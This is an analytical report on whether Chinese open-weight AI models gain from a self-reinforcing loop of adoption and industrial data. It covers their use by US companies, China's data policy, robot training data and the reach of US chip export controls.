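| DoorDash | 25 model families | Probably inventory, among other things | Unknown |
| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | The base for Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool | Unknown |

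*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory as the uses of Chinese models at Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. The first two fit Airbnb and Anysphere, which leaves inventory for DoorDash, but that match is partly a guess.

Airbnb, for example, makes wide use of Qwen but sends little back to its developer, Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The statement was good publicity for Alibaba, but Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them. DoorDash said the same. Airbnb's customer conversations could show engineers where Qwen misunderstands a guest,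 but the model runs on American servers, so that information goes to Airbnb rather than Alibaba.

Moonshot may have learned more from Anysphere. Anysphere trained Kimi K2.5 further on code and kept the resulting weights private, so Moonshot cannot build on them directly. But Anysphere described its methods in a technical report on Composer 2, which Moonshot can read.

Sometimes the original lab does not even get credit right away. The committees found that it became publicly known that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an outside developer identified the model. Moonshot evidently cares about this kind of credit, since its licence for Kimi K2 requires very large products to display the model's name.

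Luong writes that Chinese models on platforms such as Hugging Face benefit from "worldwide data contributions". This is true of datasets and derivatives that people choose to publish, but a company that runs a downloaded model privately contributes no data unless it chooses to share some.

A developer can learn much more from its model's use when it hosts the model itself, because it can see what customers ask and where the model fails, and can train on this data if its terms allow. ChatGPT's website gets far more visits than DeepSeek's, so OpenAI probably has far more conversations to learn from. Chinese labs also collect this kind of data through their own apps and APIs, which they could do without releasing their models' weights.

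### Learning from other labs' experiments

In open-source software, a user who finds a bug can write a fix and send it to the project, which can include it in the next version. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, argues that developers of open models don't get improvements back from users in this way. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers in one model, and the adjustments do not carry over to a new model that the lab trains from scratch. The developer therefore bears nearly all the cost of improving a model.

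Lambert thinks the Chinese labs save money on research. He cites work by the American research institute Ai2 and by Epoch AI, which suggests that about 80% of the computation behind a leading model goes into research and development and only about 20% into the final training run, with a wide margin of error. A lab can skip some of its own experiments when it reads in a rival's technical report that an idea works or fails.

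Suppose five labs want to test the same ten ideas. Working separately, they run fifty experiments, but if each lab tests two ideas and publishes the results, they need only ten. Real savings are much smaller, because labs pursue different ideas, omit details from their reports and repeat experiments to check that a method suits their own model. But even modest savings would matter. If research takes 80% of a lab's computation and shared results cut that by a quarter, the lab's total falls by a fifth.

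The Chinese scholars Wang Zhe and Xue Lan similarly argue that open models spread the cost of development. Their 2025 article treats these models as an "innovation commons", a shared resource that many organisations can draw on. Unlike a shared pasture, published weights do not wear out when more people use them. Getting labs to contribute is difficult, however, because a lab can also save money by reading its rivals' papers without contributing anything.

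Chinese labs have contributed a lot so far. Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, so it did not have to invent its own method. This is better evidence for the first loop than a count of derivatives, because one lab's published work went directly into another lab's leading model. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Chinese organisations openly share papers and the software for running models, as well as the models themselves.

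The sharing also has limits. Lambert writes that companies often develop open tools into private versions, so the public ones fall behind. He knows of no fully open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which has become an important part of building a strong model. Chinese labs also have not settled on a single base model because, Lambert explains, the best results come from fitting a model closely to a lab's own chips, data and software, all of which keep changing. Each lab therefore still pays for its own main training run, which costs more but preserves the variety of technical paths that Wang and Xue value.

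Developers outside China also collaborate openly in this way. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed the developers of 14 open language models in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They found that developers also worked together on datasets, tests, software frameworks, leaderboards and access to computing power. Most of this collaboration does not appear in a count of derivatives on Hugging Face.

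### Whether China gains more than others

American labs can read the Chinese reports too. Lambert accepts that closed labs learn from them, but thinks they benefit less because they are usually some months ahead and may already know what a report contains. If he is right, the benefit depends more on how advanced a lab is than on its country. Amazon, whose Ergo is somewhat behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, should be able to learn as much from Moonshot's papers as a Chinese rival at the same level.

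The exchange between Moonshot and closed American labs still favours the American labs, because they can study everything Moonshot publishes, while Moonshot sees only what they release and what their products do.

Chinese developers have also built on American models. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on R1's answers, as it did with Qwen. Luong notes that Chinese developers have fine-tuned many open Western models, and she cites reports that Meta moved away from open release partly because of worry about this.

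Llama's decline suggests that wide adoption of an open model does not reliably lead to better models and further adoption. Qwen has replaced Llama as the usual base for new derivatives on Hugging Face. By October 2025, according to Luong, models from five Chinese companies had also overtaken Meta's on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. Despite Llama's early popularity, Meta lost its lead once other companies released better open models, and Alibaba could lose its lead in the same way.

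The link from outside improvements to better new releases is the weakest part of Luong's first loop. She shows that Chinese models improved and that developers adopted them, but a simpler explanation is that the labs spent money on better models and people wanted to use them. Lambert credits Kimi K3 to scaling up known ingredients, and Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to its own post-training. Neither gives much weight to the thousands of derivatives that outsiders had made.

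Some of the gains stay with Chinese companies. A popular open model gives a young company such as Moonshot or MiniMax a valuable reputation, whatever its customers do with the weights. MiniMax is a less clear example than Moonshot because most of its revenue came from consumer apps. Luong also praises its Hailuo video models as among the best free ones, but a free model does not necessarily have open weights.

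Chinese chipmakers may benefit more from open weights than American ones do. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) write that open weights give China's chip companies a model to optimise for. A chipmaker with the weights can test its hardware on a model that customers want to run and adjust its software until the model runs well. American chipmakers can do this too, but their chips already run most AI software, so Chinese companies have more to gain.

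Habit is harder to measure, but a developer who has learned the quirks of Qwen may choose it again and recommend it to colleagues. Companies that might have competed with the makers of open models can also adopt those models instead. Constantin reports that Sarvam, an Indian lab with backing to build a national model, faced a backlash in November for reselling DeepSeek's model.

Spending data suggest that adoption by American businesses was growing from a low base. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its customers' spending on AI. Among businesses that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Those platforms also offer American open models, so the share using Chinese models must be lower. But the figures leave out companies that download a model and run it on ordinary rented servers.

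It is also unclear how much Chinese labs will earn from wide use of their models. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, found in December 2025 that the labs were trying several ways to turn adoption into business success, but that their long-term viability was uncertain. Free users bring in no revenue to pay for the next training run, so a loop based on adoption needs another source of money.

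### Switching to another model

Luong warns that reliance on Chinese base models creates "long-term dependency". She does not estimate how long it would take to replace such a model, which depends mainly on how much a company has changed it and built around it.

A company that uses an unmodified model to sort messages may be able to switch to another by simply installing it and checking that it works. If the company has fine-tuned its model, it has to repeat the training on the new one. It can reuse its data and training software, but not the adjusted weights. Engineers may also have to rewrite instructions that worked well with the old model, change the software that connects it to other systems, and find different hardware if the new model is much larger. They then have to test everything again.

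DoorDash told the committees that, by its estimate, its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The 25 model families it deployed were those that had each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

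DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence when it answered a congressional inquiry, so its six-month figure is more convincing than its reassurance about the rest. Still, a company that uses 25 model families has plenty of practice adopting new ones. The committees' general warning that replacing derivatives "can take months" describes DoorDash's hardest case better than its usual one.

The shift from Llama to Qwen shows that developers as a group can change base models within about two years. The figures count new derivatives, so they do not show whether developers replaced models already in use. A company with a working product built on Llama may have kept it and used Qwen only for new projects.

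Anysphere may soon provide a better test. It told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", but had not made a decision or set a timetable. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August. Anysphere's flagship model, Composer 2, required extra training on code, so changing its base model would be much more work than replacing a model that sorts messages.

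Anysphere would have fewer good American models to choose from. In the ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But Composer 2 uses a Kimi model that was already available in January 2026, and by December Amazon's Ergo had reached a level that closed models first reached in June. Anysphere could therefore probably switch to an American base model stronger than the Kimi model it started with, although it would be about three months behind Moonshot's newest model.

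## How use in factories produces data for better models

Factories that use AI can record its mistakes and train a better version on them, as engineers have done for years. Luong goes further and argues that Chinese factories, warehouses and robots together produce data that improve the country's models with each round of use. China has the factories and the policies for this, but neither her paper nor the Commission's later work measures how much any model improved because of data from its own use. The idea is most convincing for robots, though some of their training data comes from people in special centres rather than from robots at work.

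### A camera system in Guangdong

Luong's main example is a factory in the southern province of Guangdong, where high-definition cameras send pictures over a 5G mobile network. In her account, with a few practical details filled in, the loop would work like this:

1. Cameras photograph items on the production line, and workers mark the pictures that show a defect.
2. Engineers fine-tune a small vision model on the marked pictures.
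3. The factory runs the model on a computer at the site, where it flags suspect items as they pass.
4. Each item adds a new picture and, once someone has checked it, a record of whether the model was right.
5. Engineers train the next version on the larger collection. It may catch rarer defects or cope with a more complicated product, which in turn gives the factory richer data.

According to Luong, AI inspection cut the factory's equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Both figures come from a June 2025 press release by Huawei, the supplier. Luong does not give the cost of the system, so the net saving may be smaller. It is also unclear whether "equipment" means the machines on the line or the goods the factory makes.

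Even if the figures are right, they show only that the factory did better with AI than without it. A test of the loop would compare the first version of the model with a later one trained on data from the first version's use. Luong gives no such comparison and cites no source for the claim that factory data improve the model.

She does not name the model either. Before ChatGPT existed, manufacturers were already using image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters to find defects. The Guangdong system may therefore have been built without Qwen or any other product of the first loop.

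### Why each round may add less

Training data for a task like this need labels, such as "scratched" or "sound", which people usually have to add. But using a system can produce some labels automatically. Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre that specialises in national security, gives three examples in her written testimony to the Commission, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026): a robot succeeds or fails at a task, a routing decision shortens or lengthens delays, and an inspection system catches or misses a defect.

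The last example is harder than the other two. A sensor can detect immediately that a robot has dropped a part, but a missed defect goes unnoticed until an inspector or a customer finds it. If engineers train the next version on the old version's decisions alone, they teach it the same mistakes.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, 50 of them faulty, and its model catches 90% of the faults. The factory gains 45 pictures of faults that the model could already recognise. Pictures of the five it missed would be more useful for training, but someone has to find them first. Most of the 9,950 pictures of good parts look much like those in the existing training data.

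More data also tend to help less as the collection grows. In many machine-learning tasks, the error rate falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, n:

error rate = c × n^−0.3

Here c is a constant that depends on the task, and the exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration. With this exponent, halving the error rate takes ten times as much data. A factory that collects data at a steady pace would halve its first-month error rate by month 10, but would not halve it again until month 100, more than eight years after it started.

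Luong describes the loop as compounding, which would require data to grow much faster than that. This could happen if each improvement led many more factories to install the system or allowed it to do new kinds of work. She expects both but has no figures for either.

### Small models as the link

Luong argues that small models join the two loops because developers can adapt an open base model cheaply and a factory can run the result on its own equipment. This is largely because small models need little memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a modest graphics card. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748 billion parameters, would take up about 374 gigabytes. A model on site can also respond without waiting for a distant data centre and keep working if the connection fails.

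Luong relies on a June 2025 position paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia for the wider claim that small models will handle most tasks. They call a language model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below about 10 billion parameters. They argue that AI agents spend much of their time on narrow, repetitive steps, such as putting an answer into a fixed format, and that these steps do not need a large model.

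The researchers' cost estimate compares a model of 7 billion parameters with models of 70 to 175 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so the large models need about 10 to 25 times as much, close to the paper's range of 10 to 30. The researchers also cite test results in which recent small models matched much larger, older ones.

The researchers examined three open-source agent programs and estimated that specialised small models could handle about 40% of requests in one, 60% in another and 70% in the third. They based these estimates on the programs' designs and did not test them by replacing the large models.

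Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Smaller models have improved, as Qwen 3.8's scores show, but large models have become cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses so few of its parameters per token that it needs about one to two times the computation of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. A small model may therefore save much less in a data centre than the Nvidia researchers estimated, but it still has a large advantage on a factory computer with little memory.

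Developers of agents also still use large models. Agents produce most of the traffic on OpenRouter, where the leading models include those of DeepSeek and Z.ai. Both companies' recent flagship models have hundreds of billions of parameters. But OpenRouter's traffic excludes small models that companies run themselves, so it doesn't show whether large or small models do more work overall.

Luong gives a better example of the link than the Guangdong factory. The robotics team at Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1, which turns instructions into robot movements, by adapting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, so the team did not have to teach a model language from scratch. The first loop clearly helped robotics here, but Luong does not report that any data the robots recorded was used to train a later Qwen model.

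### What factory data can teach a general model

Luong's case for industrial data begins with a forecast by Epoch AI that leading American developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If developers have all used the same web pages, private data could become more valuable. Weinan E, a machine-learning scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in September 2025 that progress would depend more on good, varied data than on bigger models.

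However, other kinds of data can't always replace scarce text. A million pictures of circuit boards may help a model find bad solder joints without helping it write code or answer legal questions. Labs have also improved general models in other ways, such as the post-training behind GLM-5.3.

Staheli describes a more plausible route to general improvement. She says many researchers expect the next gains to come from a better understanding of the real world, stronger multi-step reasoning, and the ability to act through machines. Data from factories and logistics centres could help with all three, especially if the data record what a system did and what happened next. A robot that tries to pick up parts records much more of this than a camera that only films them.

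Some Chinese scientists expect even more from physical data. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that language models must interact with the physical world to develop an evolving "world model", an internal picture of how things behave. Luong reports that many Chinese researchers see this as a likely path to artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of thinking. These views are about where research should go, and they could be right even if today's factories contribute little.

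### China's data policy

The Chinese government has spent years trying to make data easier to collect, price and trade. Luong and USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief published on 18 August, describe the main measures.

| Date | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Party and government leaders name data a factor of production | Rank data with land, labour, capital and technology as an input to the economy |
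| 2022 | Data Twenty Articles | Set principles for rights in data, trade and the sharing of revenue |
| 2023 | National Data Administration | Give one agency charge of the data market and its standards |
| 2024 | Accounting rules take effect | Let companies record data as an asset |
| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Spread AI through industry, science, public services and government |
| July 2026 | Trial rules for registering data rights | Confirm who may hold, use and manage a dataset |

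By 10 November 2026, China had also launched a state-owned National Data Group to strengthen the data economy, according to a bulletin listed on USCC's *Research* page.

The AI+ Initiative matters most to the second loop because it promotes the use of AI, which produces the loop's data. Governments also subsidise some of this use. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, describes the loop almost directly. Luong quotes its call for "high-value scenarios" to drive both the practical use of models and their "iterative upgrading", which is good evidence of what Beijing wants to happen.

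The accounting rules work less directly. Under American and international standards, a company that spends 10 million yuan collecting and cleaning its own data normally records the full amount as an expense, which lowers its profit by that amount. In China, it can instead record the cost of qualifying data as an asset. USCC suggests that companies may take better care of data they have recorded as an asset, and they can sometimes borrow against it.

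The amounts are still small. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on China's domestic stock markets had recorded data assets worth a total of 3.8 billion yuan (about $560 million), an average of 28 million yuan each. Another 417 unlisted companies, more than 300 of them owned by local governments, had recorded data assets by March 2026.

Some of this activity had more to do with debt than with AI. Companies that borrow on behalf of local governments used securities backed by data to get around limits on their borrowing, and in June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new securities of this kind. The rules also initially value data at what it cost to produce, so a useless dataset can appear on a balance sheet at a higher value than a useful one if it cost more to collect.

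The National Data Administration's work on quality is closer to what the second loop needs. With 26 ministries, it is promoting datasets for different industries, and it reported more than 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of high-quality data by September 2025. Its "AI-Ready" standard grades a dataset partly on whether it measurably improves a model. Results from that test would be direct evidence for Luong's argument, but USCC reports only the volume of data, not the size of any improvement.

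### Who holds the data

A factory's owner might want its data, but so might the company that installed the cameras and the developer of the base model. Both could use the data to improve their products. Who benefits depends largely on where the data go.

If a factory runs Qwen on site, Alibaba doesn't receive its pictures unless the factory agrees to send them. The same is true of Airbnb's customer conversations. The factory can still improve its own version, so the loop may work well at one site without improving Alibaba's Qwen.

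If its contracts allow, a supplier that serves many factories can combine pictures from all of them and sell each customer a better system. The supplier could build up an advantage this way, but Chinese AI as a whole wouldn't automatically share it.

Chinese law does not clearly define who owns data. Instead, it recognises separate rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to manage products made from them. USCC concludes that in the short run the benefits will go to the companies that collect or process the data. But without clear ownership, they cannot be sure that their arrangements will last. The registration rules of July 2026 may reduce this uncertainty by letting authorised reviewers confirm a company's rights.

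China has also set up data exchanges, where companies can list datasets for sale. USCC finds that the share of data transactions made on or registered with official exchanges rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024. Most trade still takes place directly between companies. Estimates put the whole market at more than 200 billion yuan a year, while the largest exchanges each handle only a few billion.

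Datasets on local exchanges are often poor in quality or duplicate one another, and 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. China's large private technology companies are reluctant to share data they regard as a competitive advantage, and they distrust the state-led exchanges.

Luong reports similar problems. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. Strict rules on personal data also limit what super-apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers. These rules affect pictures of circuit boards less than customers' messages. But industrial data can fall under separate rules for "important" data, and a factory camera may also film workers.

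Staheli, by contrast, says that China directs or strongly encourages companies, universities and government bodies to share data, and can compel large organisations to pool it. American companies, she says, treat data as their own property. The August brief finds that Chinese companies guard their data too. It is more convincing on this point because it draws on evidence from the data market, though compulsion may well work for a police database or a state-owned company.

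Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, was also more positive about China's progress than the brief. According to 观察者网, he told Reuters that over the past five years China had managed to bring data together, find ways to label and refine them, and get them quickly to the organisations concerned. The brief describes progress on all three, but also a market in which much of the data is poor and many owners do not want to share.

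### How the Commission developed the argument

The Commission returned to data at a hearing on 30 April 2026. The transcript, in USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), is mainly about how China acquires data from abroad. Witnesses discussed hacking, purchases from data brokers, and cars whose cameras and microphones could gather intelligence. Leland Miller, who co-chaired the hearing, accused Beijing of working to "hoard its own data and systematically vacuum up ours".

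Edward You, a former FBI agent who now works as a consultant, described a loop outside manufacturing. He said that data from Chinese cell-therapy trials on American patients go back to China, where AI can use them to help develop the next treatments. These data have a clear route back to the developer because a trial's sponsor normally receives its results, but a factory running a downloaded model has no such arrangement with the lab that made the model.

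Of the witnesses, Staheli dealt most directly with the second loop. In her written testimony, she said only that industrial use has "the potential" to provide data and that these data "could become" an advantage. Her source for the loop itself is Luong's paper. The August brief also refers readers to Luong, and says that China "could build on" its manufacturing advantage. Neither the paper nor the brief is therefore independent confirmation of her testimony.

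USCC's main publication, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), followed on 18 November and devotes chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", to data. The August brief had left two topics for the annual report: collecting data abroad by hacking, and storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Both could help Chinese intelligence a great deal. But stolen personnel files would not help train a robot to pick up a box, so evidence of theft does little to support the second loop.

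### Robots

The argument that factory use produces data for better models is stronger for embodied AI, because the data it needs are scarce. The internet contains vast amounts of text but few records of how hard a hand should grip a cable or what happens when the cable slips. A company that makes both the robot and its software can also collect data from its own machines without buying data from a factory or persuading another developer to share.

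China has more industrial robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted more than 2 million in operation there in 2024. China installed about 295,000 that year, or 54% of new installations worldwide, compared with about 34,000 in the United States.

These numbers are a poor measure of useful data. Many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement. A welding arm that follows the same path 1,000 times a day produces 1,000 nearly identical records, and often nobody keeps them. A few dozen robots that handle unfamiliar objects, and sometimes fail, could produce more useful training data.

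China is also paying for special centres to produce robot data, which suggests that robots at work do not yet supply enough of the right kind. USCC reports that state-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere. The e-commerce company JD has launched a platform for trading embodied AI data, and humanoid robot start-ups also use simulated movements.

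This kind of data has to be paid for each time, whereas the second loop is attractive because its data is a free by-product. Other countries can also pay for such data, and they can use some of China's because the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training datasets. Luong counts these datasets among China's strengths.

Experiments show that data from one type of robot can improve a model that controls another. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of university laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' existing methods. In laboratories that already had plenty of data, the same small model did not beat one trained only on local recordings, but a model with 55 billion parameters did benefit from the pool.

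A small model soon did better than that result suggested. In 2024 a team led by Stanford University trained OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, mostly on recordings from the same pool. It beat the 55-billion-parameter model by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. The team had built it on Meta's Llama 2, so American researchers used an American model to carry out something very close to Luong's recipe of an open base model and shared physical data.

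Researchers at Tsinghua University then tested what kind of data helps most. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of robot tasks, varying the number of places and objects. Success in unfamiliar settings rose steadily as they added new places and objects. Once they had enough demonstrations of one object in one place, more made little difference. With enough variety, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places.

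If the Tsinghua results also hold in factories, another year of recordings from one production line would add little, while recordings from 100 different lines could add a lot. China probably has a greater variety of production lines than any other country, but a developer would need data from many separate companies to benefit from it, and USCC found those companies reluctant to share their data.

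## What US chip export controls reach

American export controls make it harder for Chinese labs to train the largest models and serve them to many users. They barely affect companies that fine-tune small models, which takes little computing power. Chinese companies also get around the controls by buying permitted chips, renting computers abroad and using smuggled hardware. Luong is therefore right that the controls miss much of industrial AI, but they target the wrong layer only if their main purpose is to hold back Chinese industry.

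### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by the number of bits makes different formats comparable. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

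The main thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or one with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. Without the second test, buyers could get around the first by wiring together many small, dense chips.

The table gives approximate figures for five chips, the first four made by Nvidia and the last by AMD. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory.

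| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |

The controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. A Shenzhen company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS repeated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on 31 May 2026.

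BIS also restricts the tools that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. Since 2022 it has required licences for equipment going to factories that make certain advanced memory chips or advanced processors, roughly those of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or newer. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more tools, including some made abroad with American technology, and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

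### From October 2022 to January 2026

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) and performance density fell just below the new limits.

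In January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have extended chip licensing worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, but not of open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US government's policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

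BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials presumed they would refuse such a licence. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just inside both limits.

The exporter also had to meet several conditions. It could ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and it had to fill American orders first. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. The exporter had to list any remote users from China and other restricted countries.

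The new policy applied only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere, so a Chinese company was more likely to get approval for an H200 in Beijing than in Kuala Lumpur. Congress was discussing limits on remote access to chips at about the same time, and IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the two developments as mixed signals.

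### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company that rents a computer abroad sends it data and code over the internet and gets back the results, without receiving the chips. Before November 2026, Chinese developers could generally do this legally with chips they could not import.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, closed much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a "significant volume" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million points, and that linked data centres count as one.

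The limit of 12 million points is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If a Chinese lab rented that many and got 40% of their theoretical speed, it would need about six months to train Alibaba's Qwen3 flagship and about 19 months to train Qwen3-Max, based on estimates of the computation each model required. A lab could therefore do a good deal of fine-tuning and research within the limit, but it could not train a frontier model competitively.

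Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may allow some of this business to continue. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for a user. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

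Besides covering rented computers, the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories abroad, and it formally repealed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule.

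According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS is the agency that issues export controls.

### Training, fine-tuning and serving

Chip shortages affect these three uses very differently. The table below gives estimates of how many days one chip would need for three of the jobs from earlier sections, again assuming it runs at 40% of its theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers. The totals for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are Epoch AI's speculative estimates.

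| Job | Operations | Days on one H100 | Days on one H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 million | 98 million |
| Training Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | 440,000 | 2.9 million |
| Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on R1's answers, one pass | 8 × 10^20 | 23 | 156 |

To train Grok 4 in 100 days, a lab would need almost 150,000 H100s or almost a million H20s. It would also have to link them closely, because the chips constantly exchange results during training. A chip shortage tightly limits training on this scale. It also limits experiments, which use most of a leading lab's computing power.

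Export controls hardly affect fine-tuning. Eight H20s could finish the third job in about 20 days. Many industrial jobs are smaller. A factory could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in about 20 hours on one H20. Someone has to train the base model first, but that is also feasible. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 3,000 H20s for 100 days.

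Serving a model takes little computation per request, but the requests add up:

serving computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The formula for training has a 6 in place of the 2, so serving a model takes as much computation as training it did once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Popular models can reach that point quickly. MiniMax's newest model, M4, uses 66 billion parameters per token. If it handled all 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter's customers used in one week of November 2026, it would need about 2.8 × 10^25 operations a week, nearly twice the estimate for training Qwen3-Max, and about 116,000 H100s to run them. The real number would be lower because a host can reuse earlier computation when an agent sends the same text again, but OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's traffic.

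A chip shortage therefore limits how many people a lab can serve, how long its agents can work and how large a model it can offer. The shortage restricts running models less than training them, since a lab can spread requests over many separate data centres and older chips. Open weights also ease the shortage, because hosts abroad can serve foreign customers on their own hardware.

Serving a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance but about 20% more memory bandwidth, so it is good for serving even though it is poor for training. BIS's 2023 thresholds didn't account for memory bandwidth. BIS later limited high-bandwidth memory and the bandwidth of chips like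 the H200, so the controls had begun to reach serving before Luong published her paper.

American companies are also short of chips to run their models for users. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits at busy times and that Google's chief executive called the company "supply constrained". It also reports that the price of renting an H100 had risen, although rental prices for older chips normally fall. If the companies with the best access to chips have to ration their services, Chinese companies with fewer and weaker chips are likely to have a worse shortage.

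### Evidence that the controls bite

MiniMax released M4 in early December 2026 and announced it under the title "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), and uses more than six times as many parameters per token as the company's M2 models.

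MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 at a company event in Shanghai on 6 December. He explained that limited computing power was the biggest constraint on building it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Yan also said the team coped by designing M4's attention to use only about 0.2% of the data in a calculation, or about 2,000 tokens in a text of a million. The team also used solid-state drives, which are normally for storage, directly in computation. He said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months. The chip shortage had evidently pushed MiniMax to save computation, but Yan did not think the savings had made up for it.

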